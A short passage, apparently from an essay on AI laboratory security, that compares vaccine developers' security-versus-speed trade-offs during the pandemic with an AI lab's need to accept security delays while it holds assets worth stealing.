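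Vaccine developers faced a similar choice between security and speed when patching a VPN meant interrupting people who were working from home on an urgent problem. The conflict was most severe for about a year, until the main results were public and regulators had approved the first vaccines. An AI laboratory that wants to keep its lead has to accept security delays for as long as it has anything worth stealing.
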